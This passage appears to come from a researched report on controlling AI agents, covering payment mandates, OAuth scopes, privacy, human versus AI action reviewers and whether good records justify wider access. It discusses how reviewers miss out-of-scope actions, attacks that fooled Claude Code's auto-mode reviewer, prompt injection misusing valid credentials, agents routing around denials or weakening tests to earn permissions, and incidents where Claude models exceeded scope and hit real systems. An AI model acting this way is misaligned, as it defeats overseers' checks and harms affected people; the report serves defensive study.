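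This can still go wrong with a phrase like "close to the main stage". AP2's standard conditions for an order cover the sellers and the particular items, so the agent has to turn the phrase into a list of tickets. If it misreads the seating plan and the user approves the list without noticing, every later check will pass. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to come back and confirm.

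AP2 also forbids an agent from using an open mandate for a second order unless the first has failed. But AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so other companies can't rely on the agent to follow that rule. A user can also allow repeated payments up to a total budget, and enforcing that budget again requires a record of earlier payments. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover one shopping agent delegating a mandate to another, so Maria's agent couldn't yet use it to give its sub-agent $50.

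Google's *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* announced that the company was handing the protocol (AP2) to an industry association that develops open standards. Google also released version 0.2, which added payments made while the user is away. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* dates the release to 28 April 2026. Adoption was still limited three months later, when Lumar (2026), a software company that tracks standards for agents, classed AP2 as in early pilots and listed no verified production use by a third party.

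Tomašev and colleagues see a mandate mainly as a limit on how much a user can lose. They point out that AP2 can't check the quality of the work, hold money until the work is finished, or reverse a payment. If Maria's agent pays $50 for a useless translation, the signed record may help her in a dispute, but the protocol won't return the money.

Computing power needs budgets too, because an agent stuck in a loop can use far more than anyone planned, and a malicious one may do so deliberately. A company can check a purchase when it happens, but a program uses computing power continuously. A token can't enforce a five-hour limit on a graphics processor by itself, so the platform running the program has to measure its use and stop it after five hours.

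Such budgets are hard to set for complex work, and Tomašev and colleagues expect agents to exceed them or need more quite often. They suggest that agents regularly save their progress in a standard format so another agent can continue the job. A2A, a protocol for messages between agents, already lets an agent warn its delegator that resources are running low, which helps with planning but doesn't limit what the agent uses.

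### Where the standards stand

The main standards for agents build on OAuth. Model Context Protocol (2026), the July edition of the standard for connecting agents to tools, requires authorisation servers to implement OAuth 2.1, a newer version with tighter security. According to Sage IT's *What OAuth model does MCP use*, a tool server must also check that each token was meant for it. Without that check, a malicious tool could use a token it had received to access another tool.

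The July edition also covers tasks that outlast a token. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that an agent can ask for extra permissions partway through a task while preserving its earlier requests, and can use a "refresh token" to obtain new access tokens. Renewal weakens the protection that expiry is supposed to give, because an agent that can renew a ten-minute token all week effectively has a week's access unless somebody reconsiders the grant each time. Kasselman and colleagues propose checking an agent's software and surroundings again when its own credentials are renewed. A later section covers withdrawing a token before it expires.

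These protections don't cover every tool. The Model Context Protocol makes authorisation optional, and its OAuth rules apply to connections over the web. A tool that runs on the user's machine is supposed to take its credentials from the local environment instead. Coding agents often work on that machine too, and one with command-line access may be able to read those credentials directly.

Kasselman and colleagues wrote their proposal as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. They work at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. They worry that separate efforts will produce incompatible systems, so the draft combines existing standards instead of inventing a new one. It is a working document with no official force and will expire on 7 January 2027 unless a new version replaces it.

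Meanwhile, commercial standards are multiplying. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports that Meta and Sierra are developing one with Shopify, Stripe, Walmart and others. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because probably none will.

Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, argues for open standards in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026). He thinks the growth of shopping by agents depends on a reliable way to confirm who or what is behind a transaction. Competing standards make that harder because an agent that works across several may need a credential for each, and a limit defined in one may have no equivalent in another.

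### Scopes are often too coarse

Maria's token is much more precise than many real ones. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in the Model Context Protocol and A2A as coarse-grained. Tomašev and colleagues, writing before the July edition, complained that the Model Context Protocol gave a caller full use of a tool and had no built-in way to limit that use, for example to reading. They would wrap the tool's credentials in a narrower token that only lets an agent read one project folder.

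Narrower tokens help only if services can interpret them. Maria's agent may add a limit of 20 records to a token, but a service that understands only "read" can't enforce it. The service should then reject the token, which is safe but stops the work. Each service therefore has to build support for finer limits, and its operator may see little benefit in doing so for other people's agents.

Some schemes limit access to a single transaction or operation. When a request passes through several programs inside one service, Kasselman and colleagues recommend swapping the access token for a *transaction token*, which is valid only for that transaction. A thief who found one in a log couldn't use it to increase the transaction amount. Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, SUDP, that ties the user's approval to a standardised description of one operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials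 and carries out only the operation that matches the description.

Someone still has to decide each credential's scope. South and colleagues distinguish *resource scoping*, which limits the data and tools an agent may use, from *task scoping*, which limits the work it may do. Ordinary software can enforce a rule about which folders an agent may open, but has trouble enforcing a task limit such as "draft a financial report". South and colleagues therefore propose using resource limits as the foundation and letting a language model help write them.

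In an example from South and colleagues, a user allows an agent to work on the directories for "projectAlpha" but not on folders with financial information. A model turns this into formal rules that block a folder called "financials2023", and the user checks them. The user might easily miss a folder of invoices whose name doesn't mention finance. South and colleagues acknowledge that people can overlook such errors, and they leave testing the translation to future work. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues doesn't cover how to turn a goal into a list of permissions.

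Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which a model matches permissions to a task and cryptography stops later agents from widening them. The cryptography protects the model's choice from tampering but doesn't improve it. If the model gave the first agent too much access, every token in the chain could be valid and still too broad.

### Valid credentials can carry harmful requests

A token shows that Maria authorised the agent, but not that she would want this purchase. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an attacker can trick an agent with valid credentials into misusing them, which is the confused deputy problem again. If a web page causes the sub-agent to buy 20 useless records, the service will still receive a genuine token and a permitted request.

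An authorisation server can require evidence that an agent is running approved code on an approved machine before it issues a credential. An agent deceived by prompt injection would still pass this check, because its code is unchanged. Keeping the credential away from the language model prevents the model from revealing it, but the surrounding software will still attach it to whatever request the model makes.

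Malicious users can have valid credentials too. Tomašev and colleagues note that someone can divide a harmful project into tasks that each look harmless and give them to different agents. A service that checks one task at a time may not detect the harm, even if it can identify who sent each agent.

Narrow credentials are still valuable in these cases because they limit the damage. The deceived sub-agent can waste $50 but can't empty the firm's account, and the firm can use the log to trace what went wrong. Narrow credentials help less when a single permitted action, such as deploying to live servers, could do great harm. An organisation would need other safeguards for those actions.

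### Traceability costs privacy

Agents that have to identify their users everywhere will leave a detailed record of those users' lives. South and colleagues warn that the companies that provide logins, such as Google and Facebook, could track what a person's agents do across many services. Someone who asks an agent to compare clinics might reveal a health problem to a company that has no part in their treatment.

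They suggest giving a user a different pseudonym at each service, so the services can't easily match their records. Another option is the *verifiable credential*, a signed statement that its holder can show without involving the issuer each time. The holder can also reveal only part of it, such as proof of being over 18 without a name or date of birth. AP2 uses a similar technique to show each company only the conditions it has to check. Existing login systems have tested support for renewal and revocation, and verifiable credentials need extra work to reach the same level.

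Other protections shift the privacy risk from one organisation to another. Kasselman and colleagues recommend using tokens that the service can't read, where possible, so that it learns less about the user. The service then has to ask the authorisation server what such a token allows, so the server can see when and where Maria's agent uses it.

Audit logs create a similar conflict, because the details that help a firm investigate a mistake also reveal what its employees and customers have been doing. Kasselman and colleagues recommend keeping full tokens out of the logs, but investigators still need to link each action to an agent and a user. A firm can restrict who reads the logs and delete them after a fixed period, although a short period makes errors that take months to surface harder to investigate.

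Many tasks don't need this much identification. South and colleagues note that an agent needs no special authorisation for a simple web search. Maria's agent could compare published prices without revealing who she is, and identify her only to buy records or use her account. Services would have to avoid asking for a full identity by default, which they may not want to do because customer information is valuable.

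## Whether people or AI reviewers catch dangerous actions

A reviewer can stop a harmful action before the agent carries it out. Supporters of human review expect the owner to know things that software can't, such as that the folder marked for deletion holds the only copy of a colleague's data. They also expect a reviewing model to repeat the agent's mistakes. Supporters of AI review expect people to stop reading after a few dozen requests, and a model to check the five-hundredth command as closely as the first.

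Most of the evidence comes from coding agents. It favours AI reviewers on commands anyone would recognise as dangerous, but is much less favourable on commands that are wrong only because of something the user never said.

### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a manual mode in which it asks the user before most commands and edits. In auto mode, a separate model decides instead. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using the mode in isolated environments. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, unless users had already chosen another mode. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), version 2.1.283 made it the starting mode on every plan.

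Anthropic's documentation describes a fixed order of checks:

1. The harness applies any rules the user has written to allow an action, forbid it or require a question. Auto mode suspends rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
2. It allows most reading, and edits to ordinary files in the project folder, without review.
3. It sends everything else to the reviewing model, mainly shell commands and network requests.

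The reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the results of any tool calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision with arguments the reviewer never reads, and that hostile text in a web page can't reach the reviewer directly. But if the agent asks to cancel job 417, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that number in a search or made it up.

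By default, the reviewer blocks the agent from deploying to live servers, making mass deletions, granting new permissions or sending secrets to outsiders. It lets the agent push to the project's own repository and install components that the project already lists. The coding agent from the failing-test example could therefore push its fix without asking, but not deploy it.

The user's messages can tighten or loosen these limits. "Don't push" blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, but the ban exists only in the conversation and may disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a written rule for any limit that has to last. To permit a blocked action, the user has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" doesn't permit a force-push unless it also names the branch.

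After a block, the agent learns which rule it broke and usually looks for another way. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user gets permission requests again. Approving the pending action turns auto mode back on. In the March design, a session with no user present ended when it reached either limit. Now the agent keeps working in such a session, but the blocked action doesn't run.

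### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

The largest direct comparison is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study but weren't told which behaviour it was measuring. They worked in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

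The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same set. The full comparison can be calculated from Anthropic's figures for where the two disagreed.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Requiring both a tester and auto mode to approve every command would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943.

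People also refused a smaller share of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode's rate didn't change.

Paid testers are an imperfect substitute for people who own the machine. Nothing the testers valued was at risk, and they couldn't know which folders mattered to the business. Owners have more reason to read each request, so 13.6% may well be too low for owners reviewing the first requests of the day. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful, and they may have had less pressing deadlines than working developers. There is no obvious reason why owners would avoid the decline over 50 requests.

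The choice of commands probably matters more. Spotting a clearly dangerous command takes attention, which is where people are weakest. It takes no private knowledge, so the test left out the main reason supporters of human review want people involved. A reviewer that refused every command would also have scored 100%, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the people and the AI each refused in this study.

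Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The grader was a model, like the reviewer in auto mode, so it might miss the same things.

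### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that many people approve individual requests by reflex.

The 97% figure is weak evidence of fatigue by itself, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewing model for Codex, which examines only actions that would leave the sandbox, approves about 99% of them, a rate that fatigue does not explain. The fall from 17% to 5% in the experiment is much better evidence.

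That drop changes the earlier calculation of when a question is worth asking, which used an expected loss of $100 per push from exposed customer data.

| Who reviews the push | Share of the bad pushes a person catches | Value of asking the person |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive developer | 50% | $50.00 |
| A person who performs like the average tester | 13.6% | $13.60 |
| The same person after 50 requests | 5% | $5.00 |
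| A person who checks what auto mode has already allowed | 0.6% (6 of 1,053) | $0.57 |

If nothing else is checking a push with so much at stake, it is worth asking even a tired person about it. Once a good reviewer has removed the obvious dangers, the burden of asking probably outweighs the losses it prevents. Asking about routine commands stops being worthwhile sooner, because the possible loss is much smaller.

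Asking people for approval less often may not be enough to make them careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of those seven. In a second group, a model forwarded only ten requests, including all seven, and participants blocked 54% of the seven. With groups of 34 and 44 people, the difference could easily be due to chance, but the results give no sign that fewer requests made people stricter.

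These participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, probably because they saw at most 18 requests, written in plain language. Much of what they allowed was also mild. For example, nearly nine in ten of the first group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight.

A third group wrote standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting, and reading private data. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than the first group's. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about.

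The rejected plans suggest that the size of each decision matters as well as the number of decisions. Users see a plan at a natural pause, in words they can follow, before any work would be wasted. But people also reject plans because they want a different design, so the 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. A useful experiment would hide one harmful step in a long plan and count how many people noticed it.

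Some engineers already save their attention for large decisions. Vorwerck (2026) interviewed several for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*. Chad Kunsman of the software company Gusto uses auto mode for most work but checks each call himself when a session touches live infrastructure. Kai Zhou of Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads Claude's comments on colleagues' code before they go out. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, but it also advises that people still review high-stakes changes to live systems.

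For many users, the realistic alternative to an AI reviewer is no reviewer. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of its command-line version had also written standing rules to allow some shell commands. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority inside OpenAI had approved every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a programmer might want to run.

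### How developers say they decide

For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved by default (they could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time.

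About 77% of them look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64% do so when a request is unexpected. Nearly all are comfortable with read-only access, but 62% would never give an agent sensitive data and 56% would never give it full control of the machine. These rules of thumb would catch many bad requests if people applied them every time.

Deadlines and repetitive requests make people review less carefully. One participant with three hours to deliver said, "I'm not going to read anything." Another stopped caring because the requests all looked alike. Several relax when the agent works in a sandbox, and 82% of those surveyed are more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. Anthropic's testers also worked in an environment where little could go wrong, which is another reason to be careful with its result.

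The participants' confidence seems to exceed their knowledge. In the survey, 73% said they fully understood what their agents did, yet 63% had doubted whether an agent was doing what it claimed. In the interviews, which required longer explanations, almost half of the participants described only partial understanding or none. The study relies on volunteers' accounts of their own behaviour, so the share who actually read requests is probably lower than the reported 48%.

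Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approval as a preference, because the user may only be tired or facing a deadline. This is a problem for the systems described earlier that learn from a user's past choices. Salerno and colleagues also want each request to show whether the user could undo the action.

Refusals also need to be clearer. One participant turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on by another route. He couldn't tell whether the new route respected what he had meant. A "deny" button can't distinguish "don't read my password file" from "don't do anything that needs my password". Auto mode has the same problem, because it encourages the agent to look for another way after each block.

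### When nobody has stated the rule

In March 2026, Anthropic reported early tests of auto mode, in which a model reviews agents' actions. The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff's agents. In a separate set of 52 real cases of an agent going too far, it missed 17%, or about nine cases, so the true rate could have been considerably higher or lower. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't asked it to overwrite the shared history.

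*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) then tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as clearing out old files without being told which ones. Auto mode failed to stop 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. More than a third of all changes were edits to project files, which auto mode doesn't review, but it also missed 70% of the unauthorized actions it did review.

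Models improved over the following months, but the problem remained. For *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same tasks in November on Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Claude Code's reviewer approved 54% of the out-of-scope actions that its own agent proposed, Codex's approved 93% and Qwen Code's approved 80%.

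In one task, a user asks an agent to delete old experiment files but doesn't say whose. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer approves. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that, like this one, appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, and submitted the same actions again.

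| Reviewer | Out-of-scope actions approved: original request | With the scope stated | Legitimate actions blocked: original request | With the scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The figures for the original requests differ slightly from the first run because the reviewers were inconsistent. Claude Code's reviewer approved 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three rounds.

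Replacing the reviewer with a stronger model from the same company didn't reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code. For Claude Code, misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model refused to carry out the second stage of the review and the product treats a refusal as a block. The stronger model also blocked 134 of 224 legitimate actions in another set of tasks, compared with 23 for the original reviewer.

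Supporters of human approval expect people to do better here, since the owner may know whose files they are, but neither study tested people on these actions. If a model misses 80% of the bad actions and an attentive owner would catch half of those it misses, asking the owner about the push in the earlier example is again worth $40. If the owner has already answered 50 requests, asking is worth about $4.

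Stating the rule at the start works better than either kind of reviewer. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with an added sentence stating the rule, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. One question at the start, such as "whose files may I delete?", could therefore replace many later ones. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang and colleagues didn't measure how much effort it would take to get such rules from real users, who may not think of a rule until an agent breaks it.

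A clear request doesn't help when the command doesn't show what it will do. In one case from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), a user asked an agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. A person who saw only the command would probably have allowed it too. A reviewing model that was given a short report of the command's effects blocked it, and the agent found a safe way to finish. The median report was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 for the raw record, so a person might read one too.

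### The case against model reviewers

One objection is that users can't see how the model reaches its decisions. Michael and Roesner argue that a permission system must be open about when and how it uses a language model. Claude Code's auto mode does better than the hidden reviews they found in Claude's chatbot, because users can see that it is on and switch it off. But when a reviewer wrongly allows something, it may be impossible to find out why. Codex's reviewer still made 17 misses in one run with the scope stated. Yang and colleagues couldn't explain 10 of them because the records lacked the reviewer's full reasoning.

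Errors that the reviewer shares with the agent are a more serious problem. When auto mode launched, Willison noted in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model that users could also choose for the agent. In the tests by Yang and colleagues, Qwen Code used the same model for the agent and the reviewer.

If an agent proposes a harmful action with probability a, and the reviewer misses a share m of such actions, harm gets through at a rate of

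a × m.

The value of m should be the reviewer's miss rate on the harmful actions that *this agent* proposes, which may be much higher than its miss rate on examples written by researchers. If one proposed action in 1,000 is harmful and the reviewer misses 11% of those, as in Anthropic's experiment, about one action in 9,000 does harm. If the reviewer instead misses 80%, because it misreads requests in the same way as the agent, one action in 1,250 does harm.

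Using an AI reviewer from another company might reduce the mistakes it shares with the agent, but not eliminate them. Yang and colleagues tested nine models with the same procedure. The model that best separated permitted from forbidden actions still missed 29% of the forbidden ones and blocked 30% of the permitted ones. When the request leaves out the relevant rule, every model lacks that information, whichever company made it.

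Someone may also deceive the AI reviewer on purpose. The research company Apollo spent two weeks attacking auto mode for Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't the miss rate for ordinary use. But a successful attack on a model can work against every customer who relies on it, whereas human reviewers don't all stop paying attention at the same moment.

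In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But even without a reviewer, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models. Because those models resisted nearly every attack themselves, the test is weak evidence of how much the reviewer added.

The agent could also try to deceive the reviewer. Withholding the agent's explanations from the reviewer removes one way for it to argue for a bad action, a protection that a person who reads the agent's account of a command lacks. Even so, Trębacz and colleagues warn against counting OpenAI's reviewer as a defence against a model that is hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

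## Whether a good record justifies wider access

When an agent has passed hundreds of reviews without trouble, somebody will eventually suggest giving it more access. People who favour earned access regard this as ordinary good management. They think an employer who ignored a record of 2,000 clean code changes would be wasting a useful agent.

Others want limits that stay fixed however well an agent performs. Zhang and Zhang accept that a good record can justify letting an agent use more of the authority its user has already agreed to, but they object to schemes in which the record raises the limit itself. The two sides therefore agree about many increases in access, but not about letting a coding agent deploy to live servers just because its earlier changes passed their tests.

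The argument for that promotion depends on three assumptions:

- the record is accurate and complete
- the agent will behave with wider access as it did with narrow access
- whatever made it behave well will still be there.

Even if all three hold, the owner can use a record to estimate the failure rate only for the kinds of task it includes. After n tasks without a failure, the owner can be about 95% confident that the failure rate on such tasks is below 3/n. For 2,000 pushes without a failure, that limit is about one in 670. The owner can't calculate a limit for deployments from the same record, because the agent hasn't made any.

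### A ceiling that the record can't raise

In Zhang and Zhang's model, the user fixes three things when granting access. The *effect ceiling*, B, is the set of all effects the agent may ever produce under the grant. The initial *active authority*, P, is the part of B the agent can use at the start. The *transition envelope* is a list of the kinds of change that the grant may survive.

During the work, the software around the model can propose a different active authority. A monitor that the agent can't modify then applies the rule

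P = P<sub>proposed</sub> ∩ B,

which keeps only the effects that are in both the proposal and the ceiling.

Suppose a developer sets a ceiling of reading, editing and pushing for the coding agent, and starts it with reading and editing only.

| Moment | Proposed authority | Evidence needed? | Active authority afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tests pass | Read, edit, push, deploy | Yes | Read, edit, push |
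| The agent writes up its work | Read | No | Read |
| A colleague reports another bug | Read, edit | Yes | Read, edit |

If the developer chose test results as the evidence for allowing pushes, the agent gets permission to push when it passes the tests. It doesn't get permission to deploy, however many tests it passes, because deployment is outside B. Only a new grant from the developer can add deployment to B.

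An agent's authority can be reduced freely, as with Progent's rules, because a reduction allows no new effects. Adding authority requires evidence because the agent might mishandle it. Replacing one permission with another counts as adding authority, since the new permission may be more dangerous.

The rule doesn't require authority to be lowered again. Test results that justified pushing once continue to justify it, so the active authority will tend to rise to the ceiling and stay there. Zhang and Zhang suggest removing any permission that the agent hasn't used for a set number of steps. This should reduce accidents, but it wouldn't stop an attacker, who could have the agent earn the permission again in the same way.

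A fixed ceiling rules out automatic promotion, but a person can still issue a new grant with a higher ceiling based on the evidence. The model doesn't cover how the developer should make that decision, though most developers would probably look at the agent's record. California's driving permits also require approval for wider access, because a company's test miles don't extend its permit until the state approves the change. A scheme in which good performance eventually removes the last limit does not fit the model.

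### Why effects stay below the ceiling

Zhang and Zhang prove that no change in the agent can produce an effect the user did not allow. For an action a, Req(a) is the set of effects that the monitor has verified the action is requesting, and Eff(S, a) is the set of effects the action actually has when the system is in state S. The two can differ, for example when someone has altered a tool without changing its name.

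The theorem has four assumptions:

1. Every protected effect has to pass through the monitor (complete mediation).
2. The monitor never underestimates an action, so Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a).
3. All active authority, including any that the agent delegates, lies within a ceiling that the user set.
4. The agent can't control the monitor.

The monitor admits an action only if its requested effects lie within the active authority, so Req(a) ⊆ P. The rule above guarantees that P ⊆ B. For every action the monitor admits, therefore,

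Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a) ⊆ P ⊆ B.

Under the first assumption, only actions that the monitor admitted can cause protected effects, so every protected effect lies within B. The third assumption extends this to helper agents.

The proof does not depend on the agent's record, so if an attacker faked every test result, the coding agent would gain permission to push but still couldn't deploy. The ceiling's main advantage is that the owner can use imperfect evidence to adjust the agent's authority below it, without needing that evidence to withstand an attacker.

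The proof is short because its assumptions are strong, and the second is the hardest to meet. Zhang and Zhang describe a system that loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its usual tests, but the output goes to an outside server. The monitor receives a request to run a local test and approves it because the grant allows local tests. It applies its rules correctly, but its information about the system is out of date, so the agent can repeat the leak any number of times.

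The theorem also treats effects one at a time, so it doesn't rule out a leak that combines two permitted effects. It doesn't help anyone choose B, either. If the developer had included deployment in B from the start, the theorem would still hold but would protect customers much less.

### Changes that suspend a grant

A ceiling limits what an agent can do, but the user also granted access with a particular agent and job in mind. Zhang and Zhang list six kinds of change that can make a grant outdated.

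| What changes | Example | Why the grant may no longer fit |
|---|---|---|
| What controls the agent | A new model, or a lesson saved in memory | Something different now chooses the actions |
| Capability | A new tool, credential or network connection | The same task may have new effects |
| Delegation | A new helper agent | The user never evaluated the helper |
| Task phase | Moving from editing to pushing | The next action may be harder to undo |
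| Trust | Text from a web page becomes a standing instruction | An outsider may influence later actions |
| Enforcement | A weaker sandbox, or less logging | The protection that made the grant acceptable may be gone |

When granting access, the user states which of these changes may occur without suspending the grant. If any other change occurs, the monitor suspends the grant before the next protected action, even if that action is below the ceiling. The coding agent, whose ceiling is reading, editing and pushing, could have its grant suspended in several ways.

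The agent might read a bug report in which a stranger recommends skipping the slow security tests, and save that advice in its memory as a rule. Its permissions haven't changed, but the developer let it push code because it ran those tests, and now a stranger's advice affects what it publishes.

A colleague might replace the agent's test program with one from another company. The new program needs only the permissions the old one had, so the change stays within the limit on the agent's access. But the developer has never judged whether the new program is trustworthy, and its results may be the evidence used to justify letting the agent push code.

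The change of phase is the simplest case because the agent stays the same. Pushing is within the ceiling, but the developer may have wanted a say before work that affected only one machine starts to affect colleagues. If the developer leaves that transition off the list, the monitor stops the agent before it pushes.

However, a strict list could make an agent almost unusable. Agents that work for weeks constantly save things to memory, and if each save suspended the grant, users would soon renew it without checking what had changed. Zhang and Zhang would ask whether the changed part can influence a protected action. Saving a web page's advice as a rule matters, but reading the page to answer one question may not.

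Software can't always make this distinction. If a provider changes the model without informing its customers, the monitor has nothing to detect. Several permitted changes can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent might add an allowed component and then make an allowed edit to a settings file, and the two changes together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang call this the principal open problem in their model. They haven't measured how often a monitor would suspend grants unnecessarily, and that rate will largely determine whether anyone uses the idea.

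### Evidence that the agent produces itself

An agent produces much of its own record. It runs the tests, writes the log messages and reports when a job is finished. If the coding agent earns permission to push by passing tests that it can edit, it can get that permission by weakening the tests. It may do this without intending to deceive anyone, because changing a test can be the easiest way to make it pass.

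Zhang and Zhang apply this to a scheme with several stages. If an agent can produce all the evidence for each promotion, its current stage gives no protection against an attacker who controls it, because the attacker can make it produce that evidence. The scheme limits the attacker only to the highest stage the agent can reach through its own conduct. If the last stage of such a scheme allows deployment to every customer, the employer should therefore assume, when planning for attacks, that a new agent could reach it.

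The remedy is to require at least one piece of evidence that the agent can't produce with the access it has, such as an independent evaluation, an outside audit or a person's signature. For the coding agent, another team could keep a second set of tests on a server that the agent can neither read nor change. A signature is weaker evidence if the person signs as readily as most people approve permission requests. An agent can't shorten a minimum waiting period either, but the passage of time is weak evidence of how well the agent behaves.

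Records that agents produce are still useful for catching ordinary mistakes. If an employer has already set a limit on access, it can reasonably use error rates to decide how much access within that limit a new agent should start with, since an error in the evidence can't take the agent past the limit.

An honest record may also be incomplete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, which found three cases in which the company's Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. A fourth turned up in August, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no others as serious, but few employers could search on that scale.

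The record of what access the models had was wrong too. In all four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Counting those sessions as good or bad behaviour in a sealed environment would therefore have been a mistake.

### Good conduct under narrow access

A coding agent that has spent six months in a sandbox without network access will have leaked nothing to outsiders. That record shows the sandbox works, but it is almost no evidence of whether the agent would leak data with network access, because the agent never had the chance.

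Wider access also brings unfamiliar work and gives attackers more to gain by deceiving the agent. An owner can test how the agent handles some of this in a realistic simulation, but a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Although the network was simulated, AISI had deliberately left real internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended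 scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

All 43 runs had internet access, so they can't show how much that access changed the model's behaviour. It might have tried similar things in a sealed network, but there the attempts would have harmed no outsiders, and a record that counted only harm would have looked clean.

Owners can narrow this gap by testing how an agent uses new access before fully granting it. The coding agent could deploy to a copy of the live service with invented customers, or deploy one harmless change while an engineer watches. Either test would give more direct evidence about deployment than thousands more pushes.

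### When an agent is safe because it can't do much

An agent may have behaved well because it reliably respects limits, or because it wasn't able to do anything worse. Its record can look the same in either case, but only the first gives much reason to expect a more capable version to behave well.

Let q be the chance that an agent attempts something seriously harmful during a task, and s the chance that an attempt succeeds. Harm then occurs at a rate of

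q × s.

An agent's record of harm does not separate how often it attempts harm from how often those attempts succeed. After 1,000 tasks without harm, the owner can be fairly confident that the agent does harm in fewer than 0.3% of tasks. But if the agent is so unskilled that only 1% of its attempts would succeed, it could still be attempting harm in up to 30% of tasks. If an upgrade then raised the success rate to 50% without changing how often the agent attempts harm, it could do harm in up to 15% of tasks with the same permissions as before.

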